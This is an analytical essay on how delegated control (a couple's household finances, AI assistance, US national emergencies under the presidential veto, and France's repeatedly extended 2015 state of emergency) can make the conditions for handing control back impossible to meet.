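# Exit conditions for delegated control that become impossible to satisfy

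## What an exit condition is and how delegation can put it out of reach

Delegated control is an arrangement in which one party runs something on another's behalf for a time. For example, a regent governs for a king who is still a child, a cabinet takes emergency powers during a flood, an autopilot flies an airliner between climb and descent, or a company lets an AI system answer its customers. In each case somebody expects control to come back, and the exit condition is the written or commonly understood statement of when it should. Often this works well enough, because the king comes of age or the water falls. But the arrangement itself can change the people who should take over again, or take away what they need to meet the condition, so that the condition stays in force but nobody can satisfy it.

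Suppose Ruth and Daniel know equally little about money when they move in together. Daniel takes over the bills, taxes and savings because Ruth already does most of the cooking and driving, and they agree that she will take the accounts back once she can manage them. Ruth is the *delegator*, the person who hands over control and intends to get it back. Daniel is the *delegate*, who holds it in the meantime. Their *exit condition* is that Ruth can manage the accounts. The *handback* is the return of working control to Ruth, which requires more than Daniel stopping. If Daniel dies, the bank may put every account in Ruth's name within weeks. But the handback happens only when she can tell which letters matter and what to do about them, and she may never learn to do that.

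Consumer researchers Ward and Lynch studied real couples of this kind in *On a Need-to-Know Basis* (2017). They found that couples often decide who manages the money by how they divide other household tasks, not by who knows more about finances. The partner in charge then learned more from new financial information and, in longer relationships, was the more knowledgeable one. UT Austin News, in *Gap in Financial Literacy Widens for Couples the Longer the Relationship Lasts* (2018), went further, reporting that the other partner's knowledge declines and that such partners struggled when the researchers asked them to make financial decisions alone. Ward and Lynch's own summary claims only that partners with little responsibility do not gain knowledge. That is the safer reading, because their evidence on this point compares couples at different stages of a relationship rather than following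 the same couples over time.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the same gap between stopping and handing back in organisations that withdraw an AI system. Managers tend to assume that the old competence will return by itself, but they may find too few skilled staff and little confidence in human judgement. Frimpong bases this argument on earlier studies of automation and adds no new measurements. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a widow who has all the passwords but no idea what to do with them lacks control, because she can set goals but cannot reliably achieve them.

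### Dates, events and thresholds

An exit condition can be a date. Under a *sunset clause*, for example, the power lapses on a fixed day unless somebody renews it. The condition can also be an event, such as the end of a war or the fall of a river below a certain mark. Or it can be a *capability threshold*, which requires the delegator to show a given level of skill or capacity, as Ruth must.

A date will arrive whatever happens to the delegator, but people with the power of renewal can keep moving it, and it can return control on time to someone who no longer knows how to use it. An event needs a *judge of the condition*, whoever decides whether it has come about, and much depends on what the judge gains or loses by saying yes. Still, whether the river falls doesn't depend on what the delegator has forgotten. A capability threshold is far more vulnerable because it depends on the delegator's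 own abilities, and the delegation changes how the delegator spends every working day.

Governments have written such thresholds for whole peoples. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine*, put certain communities of the former Turkish Empire under the advice and assistance of an outside power "until such time as they are able to stand alone". The phrase includes no test for when a people can stand alone. In Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly (1960) rejected such thresholds, declaring that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

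The objection is much older than either text. In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), Kant discussed the saying that a certain people, or a landowner's bondmen, were not yet ripe for freedom. He answered that on that view freedom would never arrive, because "one can't ripen to this freedom without being free already". In *Milton* (1825), Macaulay compared politicians who held such views to the fool who would not go into the water until he had learnt to swim.

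Kant's version is the more careful of the two. He expected people's first attempts at freedom to be crude, and usually to leave them in a more painful and dangerous position than when they lived under someone else's orders and care. He accepted that circumstances might force rulers to postpone freedom, even for a very long time. But he rejected the principle that subject people are unfit for freedom and that their rulers may therefore withhold it indefinitely.

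### The right to decide and control over decisions

A handback can restore all of a delegator's rights without changing anything else, including who effectively controls decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Their model has a principal, who corresponds to the delegator, and an agent, who corresponds to the delegate. They face several projects that look alike at first, though at least one would be a disaster. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each must put in more effort to raise that probability.

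Suppose the principal keeps the right to overrule. When she knows the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. When only the agent knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, since a blind choice of her own might land on the disaster. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests coincide. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

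E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB

and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1, α is 0.5 and e is 0.9. If the principal is informed 80% of the time, she leaves the decision to the agent in 18% of cases and her expected payoff is 0.89. If she is informed only 20% of the time, those figures become 72% and 0.56, even though she has the same right to overrule him.

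Aghion and Tirole argue that the principal may benefit from this, because an agent who is seldom overruled has more reason to gather information. But if she also gives away the formal right to decide, she has less reason to stay informed, and in equilibrium she learns less. Their model covers a single decision, so a principal who took the right back could study harder the next time, but she can't make up the loss that quickly when skill or knowledge takes years to rebuild.

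They come closest to describing a handback in a short passage on what they call contingent delegation. The agent starts without prior approval, and the principal can stop him later at a cost, c. She does so only when the stake exceeds c. Impeaching a president is one of their examples. They treat c as fixed. If it rose while the agent was in charge, until it exceeded the largest stake she could ever face, she would keep the power to intervene but never have a reason to use it.

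The distinction also applies to software. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still formally approve the decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns of organisations putting a person with no meaningful control into a chain of AI agents merely to absorb the liability.

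### Five ways to block an exit

A *blocked exit condition* is one that the delegation itself makes impossible or nearly impossible to meet. This can happen in at least five ways, any of which could occur in Ruth's case.

The most familiar way delegation can put an exit condition out of reach is loss of skill. Ruth stops reading the statements and after some years cannot follow them. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, recounts a field experiment in which students who had worked with a plain GPT-4 interface did worse than a control group once it was gone. According to *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), frameworks for human control over AI tend to treat people's capacity to take over as stable and always available, so designers often make the mistake of building a way back in without ensuring that anyone can still use it.

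Delegation can also remove the resources needed to take back control. Daniel may control the savings that would pay for Ruth's bookkeeping course. An insurer that dismissed its claims staff when the software arrived cannot switch the software off and pay claims the next day, even if the former staff are still skilled and work nearby. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that retain the authority to shut a system down but lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

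Sometimes the delegator can do the work but has no way to show it. If Daniel wants proof that Ruth can handle a tax return, the natural proof is one she has handled, but Daniel has filed them all. A judge may take her empty record for incapacity even if she has lost no ability.

An exit condition can also depend on the delegate's consent. If the couple had agreed that Ruth would take over when Daniel thought her ready, Daniel would be both delegate and judge. He could keep saying no in good faith, because he knows the accounts, notices every slip, and would share the loss from a bad one. Kant remarked that ruling is easier for those who adopt the principle that their subjects are unfit. Aghion and Tirole mention a related trap, in which several superiors must all agree before they can intervene, so a single hold-out keeps the agent in place.

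The time needed to take back control can also run out. Daniel collapses the evening before a mortgage deadline, leaving Ruth one night to sort out what would have taken her a month. If she had been running the accounts herself, she would have known where everything stood and would not have needed the month. Aghion and Tirole note that this happens more slowly in company boardrooms, where directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it as it is. With fast machines, a person may have only a few seconds to step in.

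The threshold itself can also rise. When Daniel took over, the couple had a rent payment and one bank account. Fifteen years later they have a mortgage, two pensions and a small company. Ruth knows exactly what she knew at the start, but that is no longer enough. Chin and colleagues borrow the principle of requisite variety from cybernetics, which holds that whoever is in control needs enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that get in the way. A more complex operation meets more kinds of disturbance, so the person who takes it back needs more capacity.

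A delegate may be given more work for reasons that have little to do with what the delegator wants. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, observes that organisations under productivity pressure ratchet delegation upward. In response, it says a team must always be able to return a piece of work to a person "without friction or stigma", which assumes that someone can still do the work.

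### Blocked, hard or declined

Delegation puts an exit condition out of reach only if the condition would have been easier to meet had nobody delegated control. Other conditions are hard to meet for other reasons. A war may drag on regardless of who holds emergency powers, and a threshold may be so high that no amount of practice would have reached it.

Testing the delegator does not answer the question, which is about what would have happened without delegation. Heydari makes this point about AI assistance. Once the system is taken away, a test measures what its users can do now, not what they could have done had they never used it. Someone who scores 60 after two years of assistance might have scored 80 without it, or 55 if the assistance taught them something. To tell which, one needs a comparison group, or at least some knowledge of how similar people perform when they keep doing the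 work.

Ward and Lynch found in their study of couples that financial knowledge often did not decide which partner managed the money. If the less capable partner had usually stepped back, a later gap in knowledge could simply reflect that earlier difference. They also found that neither role switches nor changes in the sample over time could explain why the partners' knowledge diverged. The study was not an experiment, but it is decent evidence that handing over the money keeps a partner from learning what she will need later.

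An exit condition is blocked if the delegation makes it harder to satisfy and it is also impossible, or nearly impossible, to satisfy under the current rules. The first requirement is not enough because nearly every delegation makes its own exit a little harder. For example, a delegator who needs a week to get back into practice is inconvenienced, but the exit is not blocked.

Other conditions go unmet because somebody chooses not to meet them. Ruth might be able to run the accounts but prefer to keep her evenings free. Heydari makes the same distinction between inability and choice for people who check an AI system's output. As the system grows more reliable, each check catches fewer errors, so people have less reason to check and do it less, though they remain fully able to. From outside, this looks just like lost ability, because fewer errors come to light in both cases. Better incentives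 may bring back effort, but ability lost through disuse may need practice or retraining. Testing people under standard conditions, with a good reason to try hard, helps to show whether they have lost ability or are choosing not to check. People who choose to stop checking may also lose the ability over time.

A refusal by Daniel differs from a refusal by Ruth. If the agreement gives him the final decision, the delegation created his power to refuse, and the exit is blocked by consent in the sense above.

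### An illustrative model of skill decay

Kant's circle is easy to reproduce in numbers. The model that follows is an illustration, and its parameters are invented. Let H be the delegator's skill, with H = 1 on the day of delegation. Let p be the *practice share*, the fraction of the work that the delegator still does unaided. Each year skill moves a tenth of the way from its present level towards p:

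H(t+1) = 0.9·H(t) + 0.1·p

With a starting value of 1, this gives H(t) = p + (1 − p)·0.9^t. The delegator regains control by showing a skill of at least 0.7, and until then the rule keeps the practice share at p.

Suppose p is 0.3. Skill falls to 0.71 after five years and 0.67 after six, crossing the 0.7 threshold at about 5.3 years. Until then the delegator could take back control at any time, so the arrangement has an unstated deadline. After that, waiting makes recovery harder because skill keeps falling towards 0.3. Full practice, with p = 1, would raise skill from 0.3 to 0.7 in about 8 years, but the rule forbids full practice until skill has reached 0.7. Without delegation, p would have been 1 throughout and skill would have stayed at 1, so delegation is what put the exit condition out of reach.

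| Practice share p | Years until skill falls below 0.7 | Level at which skill settles | Years of full practice to get from that level to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 13.2 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | never | 0.7 | none |

The result in the last row also holds for any higher practice share. The term (1 − p)·0.9^t never drops below zero, so skill never drops below p. A practice share of at least 0.7 therefore keeps the exit open indefinitely, but only if the threshold does not rise. If the task comes to require a skill of 0.8, a delegator with a practice share of 0.7 falls short after about ten years.

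The figure of 0.7 is not very reliable, judging by the published model closest to this one. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), skill grows through practice and decays through disuse. When the division of work is fixed, skill settles at p/(p + Δ(1 − p)), where p is again the practice share and Δ is the strength of the decay. With Δ = 1, this equals p, as above. With Δ = 2, the default in the paper's plots, a practice share of 0.3 leaves skill at about 0.18, and holding skill at 0.7 takes a practice share of about 0.82.

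Huang and Vishnoi's main result concerns people who delegate more whenever the AI has been doing better than they do. In the model, these people settle at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, and a small difference in starting skill or reliance can decide which. A more capable AI increases the range of starting points that lead to no skill. The model is qualitative and has not been calibrated to real people, but it suggests that someone has to deliberately protect the share of work people keep for practice, because a series of individually sensible decisions to delegate can erode it. Tomašev and colleagues propose roughly this, suggesting that a system that allocates work should perhaps occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have sent to an AI, and accept the inefficiency, so that they keep their skills.

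A delegator who has already dropped below the threshold can get back above it through a trial handback, a limited period of full practice before the condition is met, with the delegate standing by. In the model, with the practice share p at 0.3, a trial that begins in year six raises skill from 0.67 to just over 0.70 within a year. A trial that begins in year ten takes about four years to reach that level, and one that begins in year twenty takes nearly seven. The trial has to end in a real handback, because a delegator who returns to a practice share of 0.3 is below the threshold again a year later.

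The equation leaves out the damage an underskilled delegator may do while relearning, which Kant expected and thought worth accepting. Ruth can spend four years relearning the household accounts with Daniel across the table, and the worst result will be some late fees. A pilot who has fallen that far below standard would have to relearn in a simulator.

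## Ending a US national emergency over a presidential veto

When a US president declares a national emergency, he gains powers that Congress has written into many separate statutes, such as the power to freeze foreigners' property, call up military reservists, or waive certain health-care rules. Congress is the delegator and the president is the delegate. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress take the powers back by majority vote. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the delegate's consent has in effect become part of the exit condition.

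### How Congress planned to end emergencies

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending the only national emergency then known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that the committee then discovered three more. President Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and over foreign trade in 1971. Becky Little, writing for History.com, identifies the third as Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency, which was still in force some forty years after the bank runs.

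The Act ended all four and set up a procedure for later ones. The president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. Every six months each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end it. Members can also introduce a resolution to end it at any time. A committee then has 15 calendar days to report the resolution, the full chamber must vote within three more days, and the other chamber follows the same timetable. If both chambers take the full time and agree on the text, they finish in a little over five weeks. Congress copied these deadlines from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, whose drafters wanted to stop committees and filibusters from blocking such measures.

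The original National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes effect once both chambers pass it and never goes to the president. Simple majorities could therefore end any emergency, even if the president objected. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that with votes every six months, members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

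### The Supreme Court restores the veto

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a House resolution to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge had suspended his deportation, but the immigration statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule the judge. The Court held that a vote of this kind is lawmaking because it changes the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president, who may sign or veto it. The House resolution met neither requirement, so it was invalid. A concurrent resolution under the National Emergencies Act needed the approval of both chambers but did not go to the president, so it met only the first requirement.

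Justice White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to choose between withholding powers that the government needed and delegating them without keeping control.

Congress amended dozens of statutes in response. In 1985 it replaced the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought Congress lost little by it. If majorities wanted an emergency to end and the president disagreed, he said, "we are at the same point of impasse" with either kind of resolution. That was true by 1985, because the Court had already deprived concurrent resolutions of legal force. Under the original Act, majorities in both houses could have ended the emergency without the president's agreement.

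Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president who vetoes a resolution to end an emergency can therefore keep the emergency in force with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Presidents can veto almost any bill to stop Congress from changing the law, but delegation also lets them use the veto to keep power that Congress lent them. Without the delegation, a president who wanted the power would have to persuade majorities in both chambers to pass a new statute. Once Congress has delegated it, the president can keep it with the support of just over a third of one chamber, which is enough to sustain a veto.

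### What has happened to the emergencies since

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. President Trump declared at least one more in August (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). The Brennan Center's status notes show that at least 47 of the 91 were in force in June, because they had been declared or renewed within the previous year. For several others, the notes record neither an ending nor a recent renewal. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. The oldest still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis.

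Presidents revoked 32 of the 34 national emergencies that the Brennan Center records as finished, at least four of them because a newer emergency covered the same subject. Another lapsed because the president did not renew it, though a separate declaration already protected the same property. Congress ended the remaining one, with the president's signature.

The annual expiry has made little difference. In 2018 an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months, because one renewal notice had come early, in January 2017, and the next came in March 2018. The president then renewed the emergency as usual, and it is still in force.

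Congress has held only two of the required reviews, both at the very beginning. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the Iran emergency in two consecutive six-month periods, and both times wrote to President Carter that there was no need to end it. Its chairman, Frank Church, had also chaired the committee that proposed the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an emergency between then and October 2005, when a representative introduced the first resolution to end one. Both chambers now seem to read "shall meet" as letting them vote every six months without requiring them to.

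On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress refused most of the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate voted 59–41. Under the 1976 rule, those votes would have ended the emergency on 14 March. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short. Both chambers passed another resolution that September, which he also vetoed, and the Senate's 53–36 vote to override fell seven votes short. President Biden ended the emergency on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. Trump reinstated it on 20 January 2025, at the start of his second term.

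Congress managed to end one emergency, the Covid-19 emergency that Trump had declared in March 2020. The Senate voted to end it twice in 2022, by 48–47 and then by 62–36, but the House had suspended the Act's fast-track procedure for Covid resolutions and did not act on either. After control of the House changed, it passed a resolution by 229–197 in February 2023. The Senate followed by 68–23 in March, and Biden signed it on 10 April. He had already announced that the emergency would end on 11 May, so Congress brought the date forward by a month. If he had vetoed the resolution, the House majority would have been 55 votes short of overriding him.

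### The tariff emergencies of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April he declared another over the trade deficit. He used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad.

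In April 2025 the Senate voted 51–48 to end the Canadian emergency. Trump promised he would "never sign" the resolution (Washington Times, 2025). In October the Senate again voted to end the emergency, 50–46, a day after a similar vote on Brazil, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*.

None of these resolutions was vetoed, because the House did not take them up. The Economic Policy Institute accused Speaker Mike Johnson of manipulating the congressional calendar to avoid a vote. In March 2025, the House had adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day toward the Act's deadlines for these emergencies, so a committee's 15 days could not run out during that session.

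A House majority had imposed the ban on votes to end the emergency and could also remove it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* describes how three Republicans joined the Democrats in February 2026 to defeat an extension of the ban. The next day, the House voted 219–211 to end the Canadian emergency. Both chambers had now voted to end it, but through different resolutions. If Trump vetoed the House's resolution, its supporters would need 68 more votes in the House to override him.

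Nine days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, holding 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to *US Supreme Court rules against Trump's tariffs in 6-3 opinion* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts also objected that, on the administration's reading, a president could impose unlimited tariffs just by declaring an emergency, and that no court could review the declaration and Congress could overturn it only with enough votes to defeat a veto.

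The ruling ended the tariffs without ending the emergencies. Trump's order of the same day, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), stopped collection of the duties but provided that the emergencies "remain in effect and shall not be affected by this order" (quoted in EY, 2026). A month later he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. It no longer supports any tariffs under IEEPA, but it can still support other actions that law allows.

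### Whether the veto or Congress keeps emergencies going

The veto may matter much less than one would expect from the two-thirds vote needed to override it. On this view, most emergencies last because Congress does nothing to end them, and it would do nothing even if a simple majority were enough.

On 18 July 2023, the House voted on ending five old emergencies, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. No resolution got more than 30 votes, and at least 381 members voted against each. Fear of a veto cannot explain such large margins. Republicans controlled the House and had little reason to protect President Biden from embarrassment, yet most of them voted to keep all five emergencies.

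Those votes also suggest why Congress leaves such emergencies in place. Most long-running emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions, so anyone who wants to keep the sanctions has to keep the emergency too. A representative may think that the fighting in Congo stopped being an American emergency years ago, but voting to end the emergency would also mean voting to release the property of people whom the government accuses of fuelling the conflict.

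Congress never used its original power to end an emergency by simple majority, but it had little occasion to. Between 1976 and the *Chadha* ruling in June 1983, presidents made only two declarations under the Act, both during the Iran hostage crisis. Few members would have wanted to end those, so the early years provide very little evidence of how Congress would behave without the veto.

The main problem with the passivity view is that a veto can discourage members long before a president uses it. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that many House Republicans who privately opposed the tariffs voted to keep the Canadian emergency because they saw no point in angering Trump over a resolution he would veto. One told the news site Semafor they were "no fan of tariffs" but saw the vote as political. In January 2026 the House also failed to override Trump's vetoes of two domestic bills that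 had passed by veto-proof margins, because many Republicans changed sides. Some of what looks like passivity may therefore be a sensible response to the veto, and the recorded votes may understate how many members want an emergency to end.

Even so, congressional inaction or agreement with the president better explains why most current emergencies remain in force. Congress declines to meet the exit condition, though nothing in the delegation prevents it from doing so. The veto matters in the few cases where a majority in Congress wants to end an emergency and the president does not, as in 2019. Congress most needs a way out in those cases.

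### Making emergencies end unless Congress approves them

Congress could get around the veto by making emergencies end unless it votes to keep them, which would leave the president nothing to veto. It has already written one power this way. On the day of the tariff ruling, Trump turned to a provision of the Trade Act of 1974 that lets a president impose tariffs for up to 150 days, after which only Congress can extend them.

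The June 2026 text of the *ARTICLE ONE Act*, a House of Representatives bill sponsored by Texas Republican Chip Roy, would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would have to approve it again every year. If Congress did not, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. Contracts the government had made under the emergency powers would end, and unspent money would return to its original purpose.

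The table compares the three rules, assuming that every member votes and that the vice president breaks ties in the president's favour.

| Rule | How Congress ends an emergency the president wants to keep | Votes the president needs to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 1976, as passed | Majorities in both chambers | 50 senators or 218 representatives |
| Amended Act, since 1985 | Two-thirds of both chambers, after a veto | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
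| ARTICLE ONE Act | Either chamber withholds approval | 50 senators and 218 representatives |

Critics can object that majorities would approve every renewal, as France's parliament did several times after the 2015 attacks. This is almost certainly true of the sanctions emergencies. The House voted 394–26 against ending the Iraq emergency, so it would presumably vote to renew it.

The bill has some protection against rubber-stamping. The president would have to list the statutes he wanted to use, and members could strike individual ones instead of having to accept or reject the whole list. He would also have to report what the emergency was costing and how long he expected it to last, or say that he could not estimate it. A majority could still approve an emergency without looking closely, but leaders who kept one off the floor, as the House leadership did in 2025, would let it expire.

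The reversal would matter most for contested emergencies. Based on the 2019 votes, the border emergency would have expired that March unless nine senators and 32 representatives had changed sides. Some might well have switched, since voting against a president is easier when his veto will keep the measure from taking effect. But Trump would have had to win them over, which he did not need to do under the existing rule.

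A reversed default can also end an emergency by accident. In March 2022, the Senate first voted to end the Covid-19 emergency, by 48–47 with five senators not voting. If a yearly renewal had been due that day, absences might have ended the emergency and the waivers that hospitals and other health-care providers relied on. The bar on declaring another emergency over the same circumstances would have made the mistake hard to repair without a new statute. The bill makes an exception if Congress is physically unable to meet, but not if it meets and cannot agree.

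The bill's biggest limitation is in its fourth section, which leaves emergencies that rely only on IEEPA under the existing rules. The Brennan Center marks just seven of the 91 declarations as not involving that law. Most of the old sanctions emergencies would therefore continue as before, and the tariff emergencies that provoked the votes of 2025 and 2026 probably would too. The practical argument for the exclusion is that it saves Senate time. The bill allows up to ten hours of Senate debate on each approval, so renewing 47 emergencies could take 470 hours a year, nearly all of it on sanctions that hardly anyone opposes. But Congress could avoid this by letting members approve uncontroversial sanctions in a batch. As drafted, the exclusion also means that the next president who tries to stretch IEEPA would not need Congress's approval to keep the emergency going.

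A president who prefers the present rule could also veto a bill to change it, such as the ARTICLE ONE Act, and 34 senators could then keep the bill from becoming law.

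## France's state of emergency and the end dates that kept moving

In a crisis, the Roman Republic's two chief magistrates, the consuls, appointed a dictator who could act without consulting anybody but had to step down within six months. Some later writer blamed the office for Rome's descent into tyranny. Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, answered that long commands had done the damage, and that no dictator appointed under the old rules had ever harmed the Republic. He gave the short term part of the credit, but the dictator also could deal only with the danger that had led to his appointment and could not alter the constitution.

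Modern sunset clauses usually keep the fixed term and let the legislature extend it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites the legal scholar Antonios Kouroutakis for English examples from about 1500. France's emergency law of 1955, which parliament wrote for the war in Algeria, follows the same pattern. The government can declare an emergency for twelve days, after which it ends unless parliament passes a new law to prolong it. In the US, the president alone can renew an emergency. The ARTICLE ONE Act would introduce roughly the French rule there, but even under that rule, the emergency that France declared in November 2015 lasted almost two years.

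### Six extensions

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris and Saint-Denis. President Hollande declared a state of emergency within hours. Prefects, who represent the state in each department, could order searches of homes by day or night without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could place people under house arrest. The authorities could also ban demonstrations and close meeting places. Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who steered the first extension through the lower house, said such measures made sense only because of their "planned obsolescence".

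| Extension law | New end date | Time added | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | 25 February 2016 | 3 months | The Paris attacks and fear of more |
| 19 February 2016 | 25 May 2016 | 3 months | A threat still at a very alarming level |
| 20 May 2016 | 25 July 2016 | 2 months | The European football championship and the Tour de France |
| 21 July 2016 | 20 January 2017 | 6 months | The Nice attack |
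| 19 December 2016 | 15 July 2017 | nearly 7 months | Foiled plots and the coming elections |
| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | 3½ months | Time to pass a new counter-terrorism law |

The third extension was supposed to be the last. The fullest account is *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle parlementaire de l'état d'urgence* by Raimbourg and Poisson (2016), two deputies, one from the majority and one from the opposition, who monitored the emergency for parliament. They describe how parliament dropped the search power in May 2016 and strengthened ordinary criminal procedure in June. On 14 July, Hollande said he did not want to renew the emergency unless something serious happened. That evening a man drove a lorry into the crowd at Nice and killed 86 people. The government asked for three more months, but parliament granted six and restored the search power.

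The 1955 law also contains one automatic stop. An extension lapses fifteen clear days after the government resigns or the president dissolves the lower house, without anyone having to decide that the danger is over. Dissolutions ended the emergencies of 1955 and 1961–62 this way, and a similar rule ended the 1958 emergency when the government changed. But when the government resigned on 6 December 2016, its successor brought the next extension forward (Sénat, 2016). Raimbourg and Poisson recommended suspending the automatic stop for the 2017 elections, because otherwise a new government might have to ask for an extension from deputies who were about to face the voters. The emergency outlasted the change of president and government that May.

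### What evidence could have ended it

The 1955 law requires either an "imminent danger" arising from serious breaches of public order or a public calamity. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, warned in February 2016 that the state of emergency could not be renewed indefinitely. But nobody referred the extension laws to the Constitutional Council, which could have tested them directly. In practice, a government that wanted the powers and a parliament that had to vote within days decided whether the condition was met.

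In the debate on the fifth extension, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *3e séance du 13 décembre 2016* (2016), the government's speaker reported that the services had foiled thirteen jihadist plots since July. He offered his figures as proof that the threat was serious and that the authorities were working well, and added that the emergency measures were producing results. A successful attack would also have supported an extension, as the attack in Nice had. If there had been neither attacks nor plots, the government could still have said that the measures were deterring them.

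Opponents of the state of emergency faced the same problem. Some argued that the attacks at Magnanville, Nice and Saint-Étienne-du-Rouvray in the summer of 2016 showed that the emergency was useless. Raimbourg and Poisson rejected this argument because the attacks that happened could not show whether others had been prevented. They also refused to justify the emergency by adding up what the police had found in people's homes.

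A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a quiet period can prove. Suppose parliament thinks it equally likely that the threat persists or has gone, and will end the emergency once it is 95% sure that it has gone. If the threat has gone, every half-year is quiet. If it persists, the emergency powers still keep a half-year quiet with probability q. After n quiet half-years, the probability that the threat has gone is

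1 / (1 + qⁿ)

With q at 0.8, parliament needs 14 quiet half-years, or seven years. If the powers work better and q is 0.95, it needs 29 years. Without the powers, q might be 0.4, and two years would be enough. The better the powers work, the longer it takes to show that they are no longer needed. This is a blocked exit condition in the sense used here, because the delegation weakens the evidence needed to end it.

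In 2016, the French condition was arguably unmet rather than blocked, since attacks continued. But waiting for the threat to pass was a poor exit condition from the start, because a country can face some risk of terrorism for decades. Terra Nova (2018), a French think tank, judged that the threat had settled in for the long term. The politicians who had to judge whether the threat had passed also faced unequal risks. Voters would long blame a minister who ended the emergency a week before an attack, but few would blame one who kept it six months too long.

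### What the monitors' counts could show

Parliament could more easily judge how much the powers added to ordinary criminal law, and the monitors had evidence on this. The police carried out 890 searches in the first week, more than 2,000 by the end of November 2015 and about 3,750 by late May 2016. By 20 December the rate had fallen below 30 a day, and it did not recover. Parliament took this evidence into account when it dropped the search power in May. By then the police had searched most of the places they had identified, and the Constitutional Council had stopped them from copying computer data.

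So evidence could count against a power, at least until the next attack. The attacks at Magnanville and Nice fell within the eight weeks when the police could not use the search power, and the murder of a priest at Saint-Étienne-du-Rouvray came five days after they got it back. Three attacks are far too few to show whether the searches made any difference, especially as the rest of the emergency remained in force throughout.

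The first 3,750 searches led to nine terrorist conspiracy investigations by the Paris anti-terrorist prosecutors, while the roughly 540 searches between late July and early December 2016 led to eleven. Raimbourg and Poisson suggest that the police had become better at choosing targets. A low number of searches is therefore hard to interpret, since it can mean that the power has served its purpose or that officials have learnt to use it well.

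Even so, twenty investigations were a modest contribution, given that the prosecutors opened 169 proceedings connected with Iraq and Syria in the same periods. The best-known operations against terrorist networks, including the one in Saint-Denis five days after the Paris attacks, all came out of ordinary judicial investigations. A separate parliamentary inquiry noted that none of the specialists it heard had given the emergency measures a particular role. Patrick Calvar, who headed domestic intelligence, did call the emergency an extraordinary tool for settling doubts about suspects. The monitors thought that this kind of intelligence was probably one of its main benefits, though they could not measure it. They also heard that searches unsettled their targets for a few hours or days at most.

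This is decent evidence that the case for the searches weakened after the first weeks. It is weaker evidence about house arrest, which works by confining people and produces no discoveries to count.

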